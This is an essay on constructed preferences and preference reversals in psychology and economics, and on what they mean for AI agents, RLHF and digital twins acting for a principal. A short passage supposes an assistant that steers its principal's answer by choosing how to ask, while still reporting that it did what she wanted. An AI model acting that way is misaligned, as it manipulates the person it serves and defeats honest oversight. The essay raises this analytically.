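# Fidelity to a Principal When Preferences Are Constructed by the Asking

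## Principals, preferences and ways of asking

People and machines often act on someone else's behalf, as when a lawyer settles a claim for a client or a software assistant books a flight for its user. The usual standard for such an agent is to do what the other person, the principal, wants. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have collected evidence that what people say they want can depend on how they are asked, and that many wants may form only during the asking. This makes it unclear what a faithful agent should be faithful to.

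Suppose a woman has won a small legal settlement and can take either $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. Her assistant asks which she wants, and she picks the $1,600. Later that day, the assistant asks for the smallest amount of cash she would accept today in place of each payment, and she names a larger amount for the $2,500. She preferred the earlier payment when she chose between them but valued the later one more when she priced them. In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review of research on such conflicts, the psychologist Slovic describes an experiment with the same two payments in which more than half of the participants contradicted themselves.

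The settlement form has room for one option, so a faithful assistant has to decide which of her answers to follow. Both questions seem to be about how she ranks the two payments, and nothing marks the choice as her true answer and the prices as the mistake. The choice may look like the natural guide because the form requires one, but the prices would look like the natural guide if she were selling her claim to a finance company.

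### What a faithful agent has to match

A principal is the person on whose behalf an agent, a model or a surrogate acts. AI companies use the word in nearly this sense. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, counts as principals the people whose instructions carry weight with Claude and for whom it acts. Claude should also consider the interests of third parties to a conversation, but they are not principals. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that covers instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A model can therefore have several principals who disagree, but the case of the woman with the settlement shows that problems can arise with only one.

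Fidelity is how well an agent's actions or predictions match what the principal wants, under a stated account of what the principal wants. Without that account, nobody can say whether the assistant did well. The assistant should take the $1,600 if she wants whatever she picks in a direct choice, but wait for the $2,500 if she wants whatever she puts the higher price on.

A common account in AI research, often left unstated, is that a system is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this preference matching and rejects it, partly because it is unclear what alignment would mean when a person's preferences conflict across contexts.

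Askell and colleagues go further and ask Claude to look for the most plausible reading of what its principals want, including their immediate desires, the goals behind those desires and standards they would not think to mention. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may well want several. This kind of interpretation would settle the choice between the two payments if the woman needed the money for, say, a course that starts in two years, but not if she has no such plan and has never considered what a delay of three and a half years is worth to her.

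Elicitation is any procedure that gets a preference from a person, such as a choice, a price, a rating, an instruction or an interview. The assistant used two of these and got two rankings.

### The classical picture

Economics and decision theory start from a classical picture in which this should not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's subjective evaluation of one thing compared with another. A ≽ B means that she finds A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, she strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A, she is indifferent, written A ~ B. The classical picture adds two conditions.

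Completeness means that for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. She can rank every pair, though some may be ties. Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

If both conditions hold and the list of options is finite, one can always write down a utility function, a rule u that gives each option a number so that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when A ≻ B. A simple way is to let u(A) be the number of options on the list that A is at least as good as. If A ≻ B, then by transitivity A's count includes everything in B's count. It also includes A itself, which B's count does not, so A gets the higher number. Maximising utility just means taking the available option with the highest number.

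The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A, pays to swap it for C, pays to swap C for B, and pays again to swap B for A. She ends up with A again, thirty cents poorer. The argument assumes that she will pay something at every step whatever has gone before, which a critic can deny. Some cases are also awkward for transitivity, such as a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

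Completeness is harder to defend as a description of real people. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best has no need to rank the other four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts such gaps in a person's preferences by how they could close. Some could close in only one way, because she already has a full ranking and just needs to look or think harder to find it. Some could close in several ways, with nothing yet determining which ranking would result. Others may never close. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Gaps that could close in several ways are especially likely to mislead an agent, because asking a question will usually produce an answer that looks just like a report of a preference the person already had.

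The classical picture also assumes that the ranking exists before anybody asks about it. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed dropping this assumption and defining preferences by choices alone, but most economists did not go that far. In practice they, and many AI researchers after them, infer a ranking from people's choices that is supposed to explain those choices. This inference requires two further principles to hold.

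Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of the options give the same ordering. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman treat two descriptions as equivalent if the person would, on reflection, regard them as describing the same problem. In one of their examples, a doctor can tell lung cancer patients that 90 of every 100 people live through surgery and the period just after it, or that 10 of every 100 die. These are the same facts, yet the wording changed how many people favoured surgery over radiation. Theorists had given up other axioms, including transitivity, when experiments went against them, but they kept invariance. Tversky and Kahneman observe that invariance is so basic that most theories assume it in how they describe the options and never state it as an axiom to test.

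Procedure invariance is the requirement that equivalent ways of eliciting a preference give the same ordering. Slovic explains it by comparing preferences to weights. To find the heavier of two objects, one can put them on opposite sides of a pan balance, or weigh each separately on a sliding scale and compare the readings. If the instruments work, both methods give the same answer, which is a large part of why it makes sense to speak of the objects' weights at all. Choosing directly between two options is like using the pan balance, and pricing each option is like using the sliding scale.

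The settlement case shows what goes wrong without procedure invariance. Call the earlier payment E and the later one L, and let c(E) and c(L) be the cash amounts she named. If pricing and choosing draw on the same ranking, each amount is exactly as good to her as the payment it stands for, so c(E) ~ E and c(L) ~ L. She named more for the later payment, and more cash is better than less, so c(L) ≻ c(E). Put together:

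L ~ c(L) ≻ c(E) ~ E

By transitivity she prefers L to E, but in the direct choice she took E. Either her preferences are circular or the two procedures do not draw on a single ranking. Either way, no utility function fits all her answers to the assistant, because u assigns a number to each payment, and her answers would need a number that also depends on the question. Description invariance matters for the same reason, because u must assign the surgery one number however the doctor words the odds.

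### Three umpires

What to do when the answers conflict depends on what one thinks an answer is. In a 1990 article that Slovic quotes at the head of his review, Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler used an old joke about three baseball umpires to lay out the possible views. The first umpire says, "I call them as I see them," the second says, "I call them as they are," and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

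The umpire who calls them as he sees them represents the view that values exist, much as body temperature does, and that people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. On this view, the woman's two answers are two readings of the same quantity, and a good assistant would work out which question distorts the reading more and correct for it.

The umpire who calls them as they are represents the view that people know their own values directly, as they know the multiplication table. If that view is right, one of her two answers was a slip, and the assistant need only point out the conflict and let her fix it.

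The umpire who says pitches are nothing until he calls them represents the view that people often form their values while being asked about them. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from the considerations the question brings to mind. A question about cash might bring to mind the size of the payments, and a choice between dates might bring to mind the wait. The woman was sincere both times, but on this view she had no earlier ranking that either answer could get right or wrong. If the assistant asks her again, it will get another answer, which may rest on different considerations.

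Tversky and Thaler thought the research fitted this last view best. Slovic agrees, but limits it to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. A woman who has taken her coffee black for thirty years presumably doesn't construct a preference when someone offers her sugar.

### Two technologies that match recorded answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model towards outputs that people rated highly or chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow a user's requests. They then show people, often paid annotators, two or more of its responses to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. People may answer on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers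 often reduce the answer to a win for one side. From these records they train a reward model, a second model that gives each output a single score, using a formula that turns wins and losses into scores. In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one stage of a longer training process, which also includes practice on problems where a program can check the answer. It is most useful for tasks that a program can't check, such as Lambert's example of deciding which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better.

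A digital twin is a language model given data about one real person so that it can answer as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) distinguishes it from a cruder kind of simulation, in which the model receives a few facts such as age, sex and party and stands for a whole segment of the population. A twin needs much more material. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) provides a public dataset of 2,058 Americans, each of whom spent about two and a half hours answering about 500 questions. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 people for about two hours, on subjects from their childhood to their views on current issues. The researchers put each transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to imitate the person. To test the twin,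 they asked it questions whose answers it had not been given and compared its answers with the person's. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) takes the same approach with new studies, pairing every human answer with the twin's answer to the same question.

In both cases the developers treat a recorded answer as the thing to match. This is reasonable if values, like body temperature, exist before anyone measures them. The record is then a measurement, maybe a poor one, that developers can improve with more annotators or better questions. But if the person formed the value in response to the question, the record reflects both the person and the question, and a different question would have produced a different record.

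In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions that RLHF developers make: each annotator has a preference about the responses, the task captures it, and pooling the annotators recovers the signal when they disagree. Earlier critics mostly attacked the pooling, but Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that annotators always have a preference to capture. Some construct one on the spot. Others have no view and answer only because the task requires an answer, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially those where one response is clearly better, probably rest on stable preferences. They worry most about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where developers most want to learn what people value.

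More data does not remove the problem. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) makes this point by contrasting constructed preferences with random noise, which developers can reduce by averaging over many answers. Suppose 60% of annotators would pick response A under one wording of the instructions and 40% under another. If a company uses only the first wording, hiring ten thousand more annotators will make its estimate of the 60% more precise but won't reveal that the figure depends on the wording.

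With twins, the damage depends on what the twin is for. A perfect twin of the woman with the settlement would choose the $1,600 and then put the higher price on the $2,500, as she did. It would forecast her answers perfectly, and Kinzinger and Hartmann want twins to reproduce such departures from textbook rationality. But someone who uses the twin to decide for her is no better off than the assistant was, and may not notice, because he will probably ask it only one of the two questions.

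An assistant talking with its principal has a further difficulty, because it usually decides how to ask. If it asks the woman to choose, it will file for the $1,600, and if it asks her for prices, it will file for the $2,500. Either way, it can truthfully report that it did what she wanted. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that a standard based only on expressed preferences cannot distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that win their agreement by shaping what they want.

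## How the form of a question builds the answer

The first evidence that people form preferences while answering came from simple gambles. In the late 1960s Slovic and his fellow psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein asked people about bets such as a 30% chance to win $16 and a 70% chance to lose $4. People relied mainly on the chances of winning and losing when they rated how attractive a bet was or chose between two bets, but mainly on the amounts of money when they put a price on a bet.

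This suggested that two bets could be designed so that the same person would choose one but put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this in three experiments in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). Each pair had a P-bet, with a high probability of winning, and a $-bet, with a large amount to win. People who chose the P-bet often put the higher price on the $-bet.

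### Bets in a Las Vegas casino

The participants in those experiments were college students, so Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the test on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer running the game. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), they analysed 53 complete games by 44 players, including seven casino dealers, a mathematician and a sheep rancher. Each player bought 250 chips and chose between the bets in 20 pairs, playing each bet after choosing it. The same 40 bets then came up one at a time, and the player named a price for each. In one pair, the P-bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24, while the $-bet had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

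The P-bet offers an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The $-bet offers a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Players chose the two about equally often, but they priced the $-bet higher about 88% of the time. Of the players who had chosen the P-bet, 87% priced the $-bet higher.

The other pairs gave similar results. Across all ten pairs of favourable bets, players priced the $-bet higher in 185 of the 229 cases where they had chosen the P-bet, or 81%. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because players chose the P-bet in 47% of these pairs but gave it the higher price in only 14%.

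A more serious worry is that people ask too much for anything they sell, out of a habit of bargaining or because they would rather play the bet than sell it. Lichtenstein and Slovic guarded against this in two ways. The first was a pricing rule that rewards honesty. After the player named her price, a spin of the roulette wheel set the dealer's offer. If the offer was at least as high as her price, she sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, she played it. Suppose a bet is worth 9 chips to her but she asks for 12. Asking for more can't raise the offer, but if the dealer offers 11, she has to play a bet she would rather have sold.

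They also included ten pairs of unfavourable bets, each made by swapping the wins and losses in a favourable pair. Players usually had to pay the dealer to take these bets away, so a habit of asking for too much would have worked against the predicted reversal, but the reversal still appeared. Of the 112 times that players chose the unfavourable $-bet, they later gave the P-bet the better price 85 times, apparently because they gave the most weight to the large possible loss when pricing the $-bet. This result is weaker than the one for favourable bets because the analysis left out about a third of the unfavourable pairs, mostly those in which players had given one bet a positive price and the other a negative one.

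The stakes were real but modest. Most players used 5-cent chips, and nobody used the $1 or $5 chips on offer. The original report records only three complete games with 25-cent chips, though Slovic's later review values each chip at 25 cents. The largest loss was $82.75.

Someone who keeps to such answers can lose money without ever playing a bet. Suppose a player prefers the P-bet in a direct choice but prices it at 8 chips and the $-bet at 20. She starts with the $-bet and swaps it for the P-bet. The dealer buys the P-bet from her for 9 chips, more than she asked, and then sells her the $-bet for 19, less than she said it was worth. She again holds the $-bet but has 10 fewer chips. Slovic reports that some participants in the early experiments persisted in the pattern that makes this possible.

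Economists took notice in 1979, when David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments they said were "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier studies, including that psychologists had run them, which might have made participants behave oddly. Grether and Plott paid participants for their decisions, controlled for the order of the tasks, let them say they were indifferent and had economists conduct the sessions. To their surprise, the preference reversals remained. Collins and James (2015) also describe the effect as robust to these changes, though later experimenters reduced or removed it in markets that repeated the tasks and penalized inconsistency.

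### Circular preferences or a change of ranking

As in the settlement case, a reversal can mean either that a person's preferences are circular (she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A) or that her ranking depends on how she is asked. A faithful agent would need to know which, because circular preferences at least stay the same each time someone asks.

In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these possibilities by adding a sum of cash to the comparison. Suppose a woman chooses the P-bet over the $-bet but prices the P-bet at $4 and the $-bet at $6. The experimenter picks an amount between her two prices, say $5, and has her choose between each bet and the $5. Her choices show where the conflict comes from:

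| $-bet or $5? | P-bet or $5? | Source of the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| $-bet | $5 | Her choices run in a circle |
| $5 | $5 | She overpriced the $-bet |
| $-bet | P-bet | She underpriced the P-bet |
| $5 | P-bet | She did both |

She has already taken the P-bet over the $-bet. If she then takes the $-bet over $5 and $5 over the P-bet, her choices alone form a circle. If she instead takes $5 over both bets, her choices are consistent with each other and conflict only with her statement that the $-bet was worth $6.

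Between 40% and 50% of the responses in this experiment were reversals, about the usual rate. Only 10% of the reversals came from circular choices. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, and overpricing of the $-bet accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. These results counted against economists' attempts to explain reversals by giving up transitivity, such as regret theory. In regret theory, people compare each outcome with what they would have had from the other option. The theory allows circular choices but doesn't allow the ranking to depend on the procedure, so it can't explain most of the reversals.

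Slovic points out that "overpriced" means only that the price was too high to fit the woman's choices. One could equally say that she "underchose" the $-bet, so an agent needs some further argument to decide which answer to obey.

### Matching the answer to the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested that people overprice long shots because they price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for the chance of losing. The adjustment is rough and usually too small, so a bet with a large prize gets a high price. For an unattractive bet, people start from the amount they could lose. People choosing between two bets have no such reason to start from the money.

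This idea later grew into the scale compatibility hypothesis, which holds that a feature of an option counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. A prize in dollars translates easily into a price in dollars, while a probability has to be converted, which takes effort and introduces error. Asking for a dollar figure also draws attention to the dollar figures in the description.

If this is right, prizes that aren't money should produce fewer reversals. Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky tested this in 1990 with three pairs of bets for money and three for prizes such as a week's pass to all the cinemas in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant. Reversals fell from 41% with money to 24% without it. The drop supports the hypothesis, but 24% is still a lot, so matching units can't be the whole explanation.

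In 1989, David Schkade and Eric Johnson found further support using a computer program that tracked how long participants spent looking at each piece of information about a bet. Participants who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing bets than when choosing between them. Those who did not reverse showed little difference.

The hypothesis also applies to choices that involve no chance. The experiment with $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years tested this. Participants chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but put a higher cash price on the later one 75% of the time. The mismatch again came mainly from overpricing, this time of the $2,500. On this account, the woman with the legal settlement gave more weight to the size of the payments when her assistant asked her to name a cash price, and more weight to the delay when it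 asked her to choose between them.

### What counts most in a choice

Around the same time, Slovic was studying another difference between choosing and naming a number. In experiments he published in 1975, people adjusted pairs of options until they found them equally good. For example, they might set a typist's speed so that she seemed as good as a slower but more accurate one. When they chose between the two in a later session, they tended to pick whichever option was better on the more important feature, although people who were indifferent would have had no reason to favor either.

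Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic developed this into the prominence hypothesis in 1988. Under this hypothesis, the most important feature weighs more when people choose between two options than when they match them by filling in a number that makes both equally attractive. In one test, people compared two road safety programmes, X and Y. Programme X saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% took X.

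Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and had to fill it in to make the two programmes equally attractive. Each person's number shows which programme they would choose if filling in numbers and choosing revealed the same preferences. Suppose the missing number is the cost of X, which was $55 million for the people who chose, and someone writes $40 million. She finds X and Y equally attractive when X costs $40 million, so she should prefer Y when X costs $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the people who filled in numbers preferred X.

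Each participant did only one of the tasks, so no one contradicted themselves. But if the groups were alike, as one would expect, well over half of the people who chose X would have favoured Y if asked for a number.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggested that the tasks prompt different ways of thinking. Someone choosing between the programmes can say that lives matter more than money and take the one that saves more, which is easy to do and easy to defend. Someone filling in a number has to decide how much money a life is worth, and many people put a lower figure on it than their choice would imply.

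Compatibility and prominence can also work together. *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values* (Irwin, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) compared improvements in air quality with improvements in consumer goods, such as a better computer. People tended to favour cleaner air when asked to choose, but the goods when asked how much they would pay for each. In the comparison with a computer upgrade, 41% of respondents reversed their preference. Some of the choice questions asked which improvement people would pay more for, and even those choices favoured clean air more than the stated amounts did.

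A change of weights may be only part of the explanation. A 1999 review led by Christopher Hsee suggests that people may feel selfish when they choose a gadget for themselves over cleaner air for a whole city, whereas people who price the two separately don't have to refuse the city anything. If so, the questions are not quite equivalent, and a person with settled values could answer them differently.

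### A model with movable weights

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic put these effects into a family of models in which the trade-off between features depends on the task. A simple version gives each bet a score for its probability of winning and a score for its payoff, then takes a weighted average:

value = w × probability score + (1 − w) × payoff score

In the classical picture, w belongs to the person. In a contingent weighting model, it belongs to the person and the task together. To see how this yields a reversal, give the P-bet invented scores of 0.9 for probability and 0.2 for payoff, and the $-bet 0.2 for probability and 0.8 for payoff. Suppose that w is 0.6 when the person chooses. Then:

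P-bet: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

$-bet: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44

She chooses the P-bet. When she prices the bets, the answer is in dollars and the payoff gets more weight, so suppose that w falls to 0.3:

P-bet: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

$-bet: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62

Now the $-bet ranks higher, although neither the bets nor their scores have changed. The two bets tie when 0.7w = 0.6(1 − w), at a w of about 0.46. A person's preference will reverse whenever her w is above that point when she chooses and below it when she prices.

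The model also implies that no change of task can reverse the order when one bet scores better on both features, because that bet wins at every value of w. Reversals require a trade-off, and they are most likely when the options are close. An agent can therefore trust an answer more when one option is better in nearly every respect than when each has a large advantage over the other.

On its own, the model is hard to test, because anyone who picks the weights after seeing the answers can fit almost any reversal. Compatibility and prominence make it testable by predicting which way the weights will move. The model also doesn't specify whether the person has a weight of her own that each task distorts, or only the weights that the tasks produce.

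### Lives saved and lives lost

Unlike these experiments, in which people gave different kinds of answer, framing experiments keep the kind of answer the same and change the description of the options. The best known is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. People choose between two programmes to fight a disease that will probably kill 600 people. In the gain version, one programme will save 200 people, and the other has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. In the loss version, 400 people will die under one programme, and the other has a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 will. As *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* recounts, 72% chose the sure programme in the gain version, but 78% chose the gamble in the loss version.

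Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, trace this to how people feel about gains and losses. The word "saved" suggests a starting point at which everyone dies, so that each survivor is a gain. Saving 600 people feels better than saving 200, but not three times as good, so a 1/3 chance of saving 600 is less attractive than saving 200 for sure. The word "die" suggests a starting point at which everyone lives. Losing 600 people feels worse than losing 400, but not one and a half times as bad, so a 2/3 chance of losing 600 seems better than losing 400 for sure.

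Critics noticed a flaw in how the sure programme is described. The gain version mentions only the 200 people who will be saved, while the loss version mentions only the 400 who will die. A reader could take each number to mean "at least" that many. She would then have good reason to prefer the sure programme in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version, and her answers wouldn't violate description invariance. Several small studies seemed to support this, because the effect usually disappeared when researchers spelled out both halves of each option.

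In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) wrote nine versions of a risky-choice problem in each of two frames, gain and loss. The descriptions of the sure option and the gamble each mentioned only the good outcome, only the bad outcome or both. Pairing every gain version with every loss version gave 81 possible framing effects. Among 906 online participants and 521 students, which outcomes the descriptions mentioned made a large difference, but the frame itself still had an effect.

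The remaining effect needed checking because it was surprising and only 97 people had seen the fully described options. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults. Each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual incomplete descriptions, people took the gamble 23.8% of the time in the gain version and 47.5% in the loss version. With complete descriptions, they took it 25.0% and 34.9% of the time.

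So the critics were right about more than half of the effect, but a gap of about ten percentage points remains between two full statements of the same facts. If the groups were otherwise alike, the wording decides at least one choice in ten. That doesn't mean most people have no view of their own about risk. Even with the usual wording, slightly more than half of DeKay's participants still took the sure option in the loss version, whereas in 1981 the majority choice had reversed between versions.

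What a description leaves out can affect a choice much more than whether it speaks of saving or dying. People chose the gamble only 11.3% of the time when the descriptions mentioned just the people the sure option would save and the gamble's chance of saving nobody. They chose it 62.0% of the time when the descriptions mentioned just the people the sure option would not save and the gamble's chance of saving everyone. Both versions used the word "saved". An assistant that summarises two options for a busy principal has to leave things out, and its omissions could strongly influence her answer even if everything it says is true.

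DeKay's best explanation for the effect that remains when the options are fully described is that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die". This makes the sure option seem slightly better in the gain version and slightly worse in the loss version. A model with this adjustment accounted for the results without a separate effect of the frame. Even the full descriptions may not have been quite equivalent to the people reading them, although the numbers were the same.

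### One option at a time

A person choosing between two bets sees both, while a person setting a price usually sees only one. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews experiments that separate this difference from the difference in the kind of answer by asking for the same kind each time.

In one experiment, students imagined hiring a programmer who could write in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one, $33,200 against $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 if it was the experienced one and $32,700 if it was the one with better grades. Everyone named a salary, so compatibility between the question and the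 answer can't explain the reversal.

Hsee and colleagues attribute this to how easy a feature is to judge on its own. Students know what a grade of 4.9 means, but not whether 70 programs is a lot. A student who sees only the experienced candidate therefore goes by the mediocre grade. One who sees both can tell that 70 is seven times as many as 10, even if she knows nothing else about KY.

In one experiment, 294 students rated a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on an unfamiliar exam score. Among students told nothing about the exam, those who saw a score of 1,100 gave an average rating of 5.13, and those who saw 1,400 gave 5.84. When students knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the averages were 3.04 and 8.30. The score affected ratings much more when students knew the range, because without it they had little basis for judging whether a score was good.

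If ease of judgment causes the reversals, making the difficult feature easier should remove them. Hsee tested this on 202 students with two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had very low sound distortion, 0.003%. The other held 20 discs and had distortion of 0.01%. All the students knew that less distortion was better, but only some learned that most models ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. These are the average prices they said they would pay:

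| What the students knew and saw | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| No range, both changers | $228 | $204 |
| No range, one changer | $212 | $256 |
| Range, both changers | $222 | $186 |
| Range, one changer | $222 | $177 |

Students who weren't given the range preferred different changers depending on whether they saw one or both, but those who were given it preferred the changer with better sound either way. This is stronger evidence than most of the studies in the review offer, because the others assume which feature is hard to judge, while Hsee varied how hard it was to judge and made the reversal go away.

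It also suggests that when a principal lacks the background to judge a number, the agent can supply that background and ask again. Some cases look like plain mistakes that she would want to correct. People who saw only one of two dinnerware sets would pay more for 24 intact pieces than for a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and some broken cups and saucers. Someone who saw both sets would have little reason to keep valuing the smaller one more.

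Other cases are harder to call mistakes. In an experiment by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Sally White, people considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, while another gave each of them $500. When people compared the two, 75% found the unequal split more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Seeing both options makes the extra $100 obvious, but it doesn't show that $100 matters more than equal treatment. Bazerman and two other colleagues later proposed that people follow what they think they should care about when they compare options, and what they want when they look at one alone. Hsee and colleagues think this could partly explain disputes over fairness, though it does little to explain choices about CD changers.

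These findings also complicate the explanation of the casino results. Players saw two bets when they chose but only one when they set a price, so both the kind of answer and the number of options changed. Hsee and colleagues accept that both changes are probably needed to explain ordinary reversals between choice and pricing.

### Arbitrary starting points

Lichtenstein and Slovic suspected that compatibility applied well beyond gambling. For example, they expected a used-car buyer to give too much weight to the seller's asking price when deciding what to offer. An asking price carries some information about the car, whereas Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec gave people uninformative starting points in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003).

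In one experiment, 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of her social security number as a price in dollars and said whether she would buy each product at that price. She then stated the most she would pay, knowing that she might really have to buy something. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

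The students' prices were still sensible relative to each other. Nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. The same pattern appeared in an experiment with an unpleasant noise. Ariely and his colleagues asked one group whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and another group whether they would do so for 50 cents. They then asked both groups how much they would need to be paid to listen for various lengths of time. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40 cents, but both asked for more when the noise lasted longer.

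This is the "coherent arbitrariness" of the title. People may have little idea what a thing is worth in dollars but a good idea of whether it is better or worse than something similar. Once they have named one price, they set the others to fit. An agent that checks its principal's answers for consistency would find nothing wrong, even if an irrelevant number had determined how high they all were.

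The strength of the effect is uncertain. When Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014, they found a much smaller difference, which chance could explain. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis had found only weak effects with other goods in 2012. The evidence doesn't establish that a random number can triple what most people will pay for most things. But whatever the size of the effect, prices that fit together are not evidence that the first one reflected a value the person already had.

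### The order in which reasons come to mind

Compatibility, prominence and anchoring describe what sways an answer but explain little about how a person forms it. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan try to explain this process with query theory, which they set out in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007). They propose that a person who has to value something asks herself a series of questions, such as what is good about having it and what is good about having the money instead. She takes these one at a time, and the wording of the task influences which comes first. Reasons she recalls early make the opposing reasons harder to recall, so she tends to end up with more support for whichever side she starts with.

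Johnson and his colleagues applied this to the well-known puzzle that people usually demand more to give up a mug than others would accept in place of receiving one. They had participants type out their thoughts as they decided. Owners tended to begin with reasons to keep the mug, and people without one tended to begin with reasons to take the money. This alone is weak evidence that the order affects the values, since people might decide first and then list reasons that fit. In a further experiment, the researchers told people which kind of reason to list first. Owners set higher values as usual when everyone followed the order that came naturally to their role, but the gap disappeared when everyone used the opposite order.

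That result is hard to explain if the reasons came only after the decision. The participants supplied the reasons themselves, and all of them had to list both kinds, which weakens the objection that instructions to begin with the advantages of money hint at the answer the experimenter wants.

Elke Weber, Johnson and several colleagues found a similar pattern with delayed rewards in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice* (2007). People were less patient when deciding whether to put off a gift certificate they could have now than when deciding whether to bring forward one due later. Those considering a delay thought first of reasons to have it now, and the difference in patience disappeared when the researchers reversed the order of the reasons.

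The woman's assistant could treat the $1,600 as hers and ask whether she would wait another three and a half years for an extra $900, or it could treat the $2,500 as hers and ask whether she would give up $900 to be paid sooner. If query theory is right, the first wording would start her thinking about what she could do with the money if she got it sooner, and the second about what she would lose by not waiting.

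## Whether unstable answers show that no preference exists

A woman's answers can change with the question even if she had a preference before anyone asked. She might make mistakes in reporting a settled preference, need practice to find out what she prefers, or take the wording of the question as a hint. Her assistant should respond differently in each case, so it needs to know what the evidence can establish.

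### The case that nothing was there

People attribute preferences to one another partly because it helps them predict what others will do. If a man prefers tea to coffee, one can guess which he will order and which he would pay more for. If his choices did not help predict what he would pay for each drink, one could describe how he chooses and how he sets prices, and positing a ranking behind both would add nothing.

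Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, came close to finding such a case. They asked 184 people about a P-bet with an 80% chance of winning £12 and a $-bet with a 25% chance of winning £50. Each person chose between the bets eight times, with many other questions in between. Participants also chose repeatedly between each bet and various sums of cash, and on four occasions moved a slider to show what each bet was worth to them. The slider task never mentioned buying or selling, so a habit of bargaining probably doesn't explain the results.

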